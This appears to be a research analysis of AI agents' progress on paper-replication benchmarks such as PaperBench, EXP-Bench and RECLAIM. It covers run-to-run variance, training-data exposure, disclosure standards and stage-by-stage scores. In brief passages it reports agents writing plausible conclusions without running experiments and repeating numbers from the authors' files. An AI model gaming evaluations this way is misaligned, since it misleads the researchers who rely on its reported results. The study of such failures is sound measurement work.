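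| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent | 18.2% | 21.7% | 19.6% |
| o1 with BasicAgent | 15.0% | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| o1 with IterativeAgent | 26.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |

Each agent's best and worst runs differ by nearly four points, and the standard deviation between runs is about 1.8 points. If one report averages a runs and another averages b runs, the 95% margin for the difference between their scores is roughly

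1.96 × 1.8 × √(1/a + 1/b)

This margin is about five points for two single runs, and about four for a single run and an average of three, as in the puzzle. Chance therefore explains very little of a 61-point gap, but it could fully explain many smaller differences between PaperBench scores. The margin may be different for recent agents and for Code-Dev.

Reports also have to state how they combine repeated attempts. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Counting the best attempt instead of the average can therefore raise the same agent's score by 18.5 percentage points.

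### Prior exposure to the papers

PaperBench's 20 papers date from July 2024, and the authors' code for almost all of them is online. Models from 2026 are therefore much more likely than those from early 2025 to have been trained on the papers and their code.

The list of blocked sites and the search of the agents' logs address the narrower problem of agents opening the authors' repository during the test.

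Checking an agent's log against a list of banned websites cannot detect code that the agent reproduces from memory, because no address appears in the log. It could also miss a copy of the code on a site outside the list, or a later project that includes the same method. Scores can therefore be inflated even when researchers follow the rules exactly.

Nobody has measured how large this effect is on PaperBench. It is probably larger on Code-Dev than on full scores, since remembered code can earn credit on Code-Dev without being run. On the full benchmark, the agent must also write a working `reproduce.sh`, which the authors' repositories do not contain, and run experiments that those repositories often leave out.

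Exposure is unlikely to explain much of the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because both models are about two years newer than the papers. It would distort a trend line from 2025 to 2026 more, making progress look faster than it was.

### What a report has to state

Reports of agent tests often leave out details needed to compare their scores. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) scored well-known benchmark papers on how fully they described the test, the agent software, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for the four on older benchmarks without agents. This was a small pilot, but the result fits the gaps in many PaperBench reports.

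Before a PaperBench score can join a trend line, the report has to state:

- which types of leaf count, and whether anyone ran the code on a fresh machine
- which papers the score covers, and how many attempts failed or went ungraded
- the exact model, its reasoning setting, and the scaffold with its version number
- the judge, and whether it graded every leaf separately
- the time limit and GPU, both for the agent and for the fresh run
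- whether the agent had internet access, which sites the testers blocked, and whether they searched the logs
- the number of runs, how the testers combined them, and how much the scores varied

Neither report gives all of this. Qwen states the type of leaf, scaffold, judge, time limit and number of runs, but not the GPU, which sites were blocked or how much scores varied between runs. Chen and colleagues give the hardware and a score for every paper, but no error bars for PaperBench.

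If two reports match on all these points, any remaining difference in their scores should come mainly from the models, chance and prior exposure. The best comparisons come from a single team that tested an older and a newer model in the same way, because even its unpublished conditions were probably the same. Few published pairs of percentage scores meet this standard.

| Older and newer model | Test and scaffold | Scores |
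|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Full PaperBench, BasicAgent | 4.1% → 13.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max | Code-Dev, BasicAgent | 64.8% → 93.0% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | CORE-Bench v1.1, Codex CLI | 84.6% → 94.9% |

The first two differences are far too large to be chance. The third is only four tasks out of 39, so it could be chance, although the models released between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 also scored higher than GPT-5.

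*AgentTime* lists full scores of 31.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 40.1% for GPT-6 Astra, which could have made them a fourth pair. But Astra's score covers only four of its nine attempts, and its lead could disappear if the missing five were on harder papers.

The full PaperBench scores from 2025 and 2026 have no model or set of submissions in common. Chen and colleagues could have linked them by rerunning Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1 under their own conditions, or by having GPT-5.4 regrade the 2025 submissions.

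## Which parts of replication improved fastest

Agents have improved most at rerunning released code and at writing new code from a paper. The best scores on both tasks rose from below 50% to above 90% in under 18 months. Much less evidence shows progress in running newly written code and matching the published numbers, where 2025 agents scored close to zero.

These results suggest that setup improved fastest, followed by implementation, then running and matching. Running and matching fairly clearly improved least in percentage points, but setup and implementation are too close to rank with confidence.

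### Scores by type of requirement in 2025

Starace and colleagues separately scored the three types of leaf node in PaperBench's grading rubrics. The agents' scores below cover all 20 papers, and the PhDs' scores cover three.

| Who did the work | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent, 12 hours | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1 with IterativeAgent, 12 hours | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
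| o1 with IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best PhD attempts, up to 48 hours | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Both agents and PhDs scored highest on code and lowest on matching results, but the agents' scores fell more steeply. The PhDs' Execution score was between a third and a quarter of their code score, while the ratio was about a sixth for o1 with 36 hours and about a twentieth for Claude. Starace and colleagues conclude that the models could write a lot of code but had trouble integrating, testing and running it.

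Tripling o1's time, which gave it an extra day, did not improve its code score, so any benefit was in the later stages. Its Result Match score rose from zero to 1.4%. Its Execution score also rose, but by an amount that could be due to chance.

Grading errors probably don't explain the low scores, because the judge graded Execution leaves (F1 of 0.82) and Result Match leaves more reliably than code.

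Most of the PhDs' overall score of 41.4% also came from code. If that score is a weighted average of the three scores in the table, code contributed between 29 and 37 of the 41.4 points.

### The first and latest scores

The table compares an early score with a later one for each part of replication that has both. Percentage points can understate progress near the top of the scale, because no score can pass 100%. The last column therefore compares the odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%).

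| Part of the work | Early score | Later score | Gain per year, in points | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup and rerunning: CORE-Bench Hard, automatic grading | 21.5%, September 2024 | 78%, December 2025 | 45 | 13 times |
| Setup and rerunning: CORE-Bench Hard, later score checked by hand | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95%, December 2025 | 59 | 70 times |
| Implementation: PaperBench Code-Dev | 43.4%, April 2025 | 93.0%, August 2026 | 37 | 17 times |
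| The whole replication: full PaperBench | 21.0%, April 2025 | 33.73%, April 2026 | 13 | 1.9 times |

The model, the scaffold and other conditions changed between the two tests in each pair, so none of these pairs is a matched comparison. Even so, the full score comes last by a wide margin on both measures.

Whether setup or implementation improved faster depends on the grading. With the hand-checked score, setup improved faster in both points per year and odds. With the automatic score, setup gained more points per year, but its odds rose slightly less than those for Code-Dev.

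The hand-checked score is probably the better guide, because the grading errors rarely affected the weak agents of 2024. But nobody hand-checked the 93.0% on Code-Dev, which could be too high if the judge passed faulty code.

Later results for setup support the high score. One agent passed all 39 tasks on the corrected CORE-Bench v1.1, and Nadgir and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100% for its pass rate. CORE-Bench also requires running the code, so these agents can evidently run experiments when the code already works.

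The best full score also limits how much running and matching new code can have improved. Code leaves carry about 55% of the weight in an average PaperBench rubric, which leaves about 45% for Execution and Result Match together. For the agent that scored 33.73%, GLM-5 with AiScientist, the combined score on those other leaves would be

(33.73 − 0.55 × code score) / 0.45

The agent scored 0% on the non-code leaves if it scored 61% on code, or 22% if its code score only matched o1's 2025 score of 43.3%. The same calculation gives o1 about 1% on the non-code leaves.

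GLM-5 probably wrote better code than o1, so it probably scored below 22% on the other leaves. However, a stricter judge could have lowered its scores on every type of leaf, which would hide some of the progress.

Even a rise from 1% to 22% would be less than half of Code-Dev's gain in percentage points, though it would be at least as large as Code-Dev's gain in odds. Running code and matching results therefore improved least in percentage points, but the full scores don't rule out fast proportional progress from a very low start.

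### Four stages of an experiment

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored the stages of an experiment separately. Its 461 tasks come from 51 papers presented in 2024 at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences.

The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed, but not the paper itself. It has 40 minutes to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and state a conclusion.

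A judge based on o3-mini compared the design, code and conclusion with the original work. It also searched the logs for forbidden shortcuts, such as opening the paper or inventing data. The researchers then ran the code from many of the remaining attempts in a clean environment. The table shows four of the five models they tested with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

| Model | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | Code both correct and executable | Everything correct and executable |
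|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18.4% | 20.3% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 35.0% | 33.2% | 13.4% | 14.9% | 0.4% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 18.2% | 19.5% | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6% | 26.2% | 9.3% | 13.8% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The best result for complete experiments, 0.5%, amounts to about two of the 420 tasks on which the researchers ran o3-mini's code.

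Unlike on PaperBench, execution does not look especially hard here. Nova Pro scored higher on execution than on implementation. But Kon and colleagues note that incorrect or placeholder code can also run without an error. When they required code to be both correct and executable, Nova Pro's score fell to zero and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell to less than half its execution score.

Conclusion scores have a similar weakness. o3-mini scored highest on conclusions, although very little of its code was both correct and executable. Agents in OpenHands often wrote plausible answers without running the experiment. A high score on a late stage is therefore weak evidence of replication unless the grader also checks the earlier work.

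Setup was still a common problem in 2025. Among failures at the execution stage, 29.4% came from missing or badly configured software. In some cases, the agent had not installed PyTorch, the library that much machine-learning code depends on. Another 23.8% came from script and file errors, such as a model name the software did not recognize.

Starting from existing code may also change which fields are difficult. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.2% on implementation for reinforcement-learning tasks, well above its overall 35.0%. On PaperBench, by contrast, reinforcement-learning papers had some of the lowest scores. The papers' repositories may already contain the simulated environments that a PaperBench agent has to set up itself.

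### Removing more of the code

AutoExperiment tests how well agents perform as they have to write more of the code. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, took four papers with working code and removed one to five functions at a time. The removed functions averaged 26 lines.

The agent receives the rest of the code, a working software setup, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper without its numerical results. It passes if all its results are within 5% of those from the original code. The benchmark therefore doesn't test installing the software or choosing the experiment, which are often difficult elsewhere.

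The last column below shows the score expected with two functions missing if success on one did not affect success on the other. It is the square of the score with one function missing.

| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing | Two missing, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
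| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With two functions missing, all four models scored lower than they would if success on each function were independent, but each score comes from only 94 tasks, so chance could explain much of the difference. With five functions missing, most models scored close to zero, which is roughly what independence predicts (0.365⁵ ≈ 0.6%).

An agent does not need a separate weakness in long tasks to score this badly. The same arithmetic would make improvement look sudden. If a newer model got each function right 90% of the time, it would succeed with five missing functions in

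0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of its attempts. Running and matching depend on many earlier steps in the same way, so their scores may stay near zero while the earlier steps improve and then rise quickly.

The surrounding code also helped when little was missing. GPT-4o scored 34.1% without access to the paper when one function was missing, almost the same as with it, but failed every task without the paper when four were missing. An agent can often fill a small gap using the rest of the program, which is much easier than implementing a method from its description.

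Writing and running code also partly overlap as skills. The agent's first attempt crashed in 69.4% of runs. The agent then got its code to run in 29.1% of runs, and in 18.6% of runs the repaired code was also correct. More than a third of the repaired programs therefore ran but gave wrong results.

Kim and colleagues also tested a version in which the model followed a fixed series of steps and could not debug its code. GPT-4o scored 8.3% in this version and 35.3% when it could choose its own actions. o3-mini's scores were closer, at 27.8% and 33.3%. Some of the recent improvement in implementation may come from agents running their code and fixing the errors.

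### Where agents still failed in 2026

Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to assign one main outcome to each of the 400 RECLAIM attempts.

| Main outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran a faithful experiment, but the result was outside the accepted range | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
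| Measured the wrong released file or model | 38 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
| Could not build or install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number that came with the authors' files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The first row has one fewer success than the judge confirmed, because one successful attempt has a different label.

Software installation was the main problem in only 24 attempts, or 8% of the labeled failures. MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest agent, accounted for 11 of the 24. Several of its failures involved packages with no prebuilt version for the cluster's processors.

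DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent, had the same problem but sometimes worked around it. On one paper, it built the missing package from source. When the authors' scoring program then ran out of memory, the agent rewrote the program and checked the new version against the original. On another paper, it replaced the package with its own version without checking it, and the judge rejected the result.

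The most common mistake was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper. Of the 63 cases, 38 involved papers without released code. In successful attempts that involved rebuilding a method, agents usually compared the new part with a number in the paper before using much GPU time. Small trial runs made less difference. Agents did them in 62% of successful attempts and about half of failed ones.

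The two strongest agents had four kinds of failure less often than the two weakest, including rebuilding a method without checking it, but they did not measure the wrong file or model less often. MiniMax-M2.7 made that mistake 13 times and Muse Spark 1.2 made it 15 times, although Muse Spark 1.2 reached partial results far more often. An agent that programs well can still miss a discrepancy between the released files and the paper.

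Results outside the accepted range also remain a problem, since the stronger agents' lead was much smaller in full reproductions than in partial results. Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that progress stalls at reproducing the reported number. All four agents date from 2026, so comparing them gives only indirect evidence of how agents change over time.

The counts also help separate matching from the earlier stages. An attempt reached the matching stage if it reproduced the result or ran a faithful experiment whose result fell outside the accepted range.

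| | Papers with released code | Papers without released code |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 268 | 132 |
| Attempts that reached the matching stage | 121 (45%) | 28 (21%) |
| Share of those that matched the result | 60 of 121 (50%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |

Agents that ran a faithful experiment matched the paper's result about half the time, with or without released code. Agents without code were less than half as likely to run a faithful experiment as agents with it, which explains almost all of their lower success rate.

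Matching results looks less difficult on RECLAIM than on PaperBench, partly because RECLAIM requires only one result per paper and tells the agent the target number. The 28 attempts without code are also a small group, and the agents may have reached the matching stage mainly on easier papers. Still, better implementation would probably raise the number of matched results even if agents became no better at matching.

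### Comparing each stage with the PhDs

The PhDs scored 8.9% on Result Match, so low scores on this stage are not unique to agents. That percentage is imprecise, though, because the rubrics for the PhDs' three papers contain only 43 Result Match leaves.

Dividing the agent's score by the PhDs' score adjusts for the difficulty of each stage. With 36 hours, o1 reached 59% of the PhDs' score on code, 36% on Execution and 16% on Result Match. The stages rank in the same order as they do by raw score, so the greater difficulty of the later stages does not fully explain the agents' low scores. The exact percentages are unreliable because the agent and the PhDs were scored on different sets of papers.

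In 2025, o1 needed 30 more points to equal the PhDs on code but only 7.5 more on Result Match. A gain of 7.5 points would therefore have closed all of the human lead in matching results but only a quarter of the lead in code.

By August 2026, the best Code-Dev scores were well above the PhDs' 72.4%. On the leaves for running code and matching results, GLM-5 could have scored anywhere from 0% to 22%, while the PhDs scored between 8.9% and 20.4%, depending on the type. GLM-5 may therefore have caught up with the PhDs on these leaves or made no progress on them since 2025, and its full score alone is not enough to tell which.
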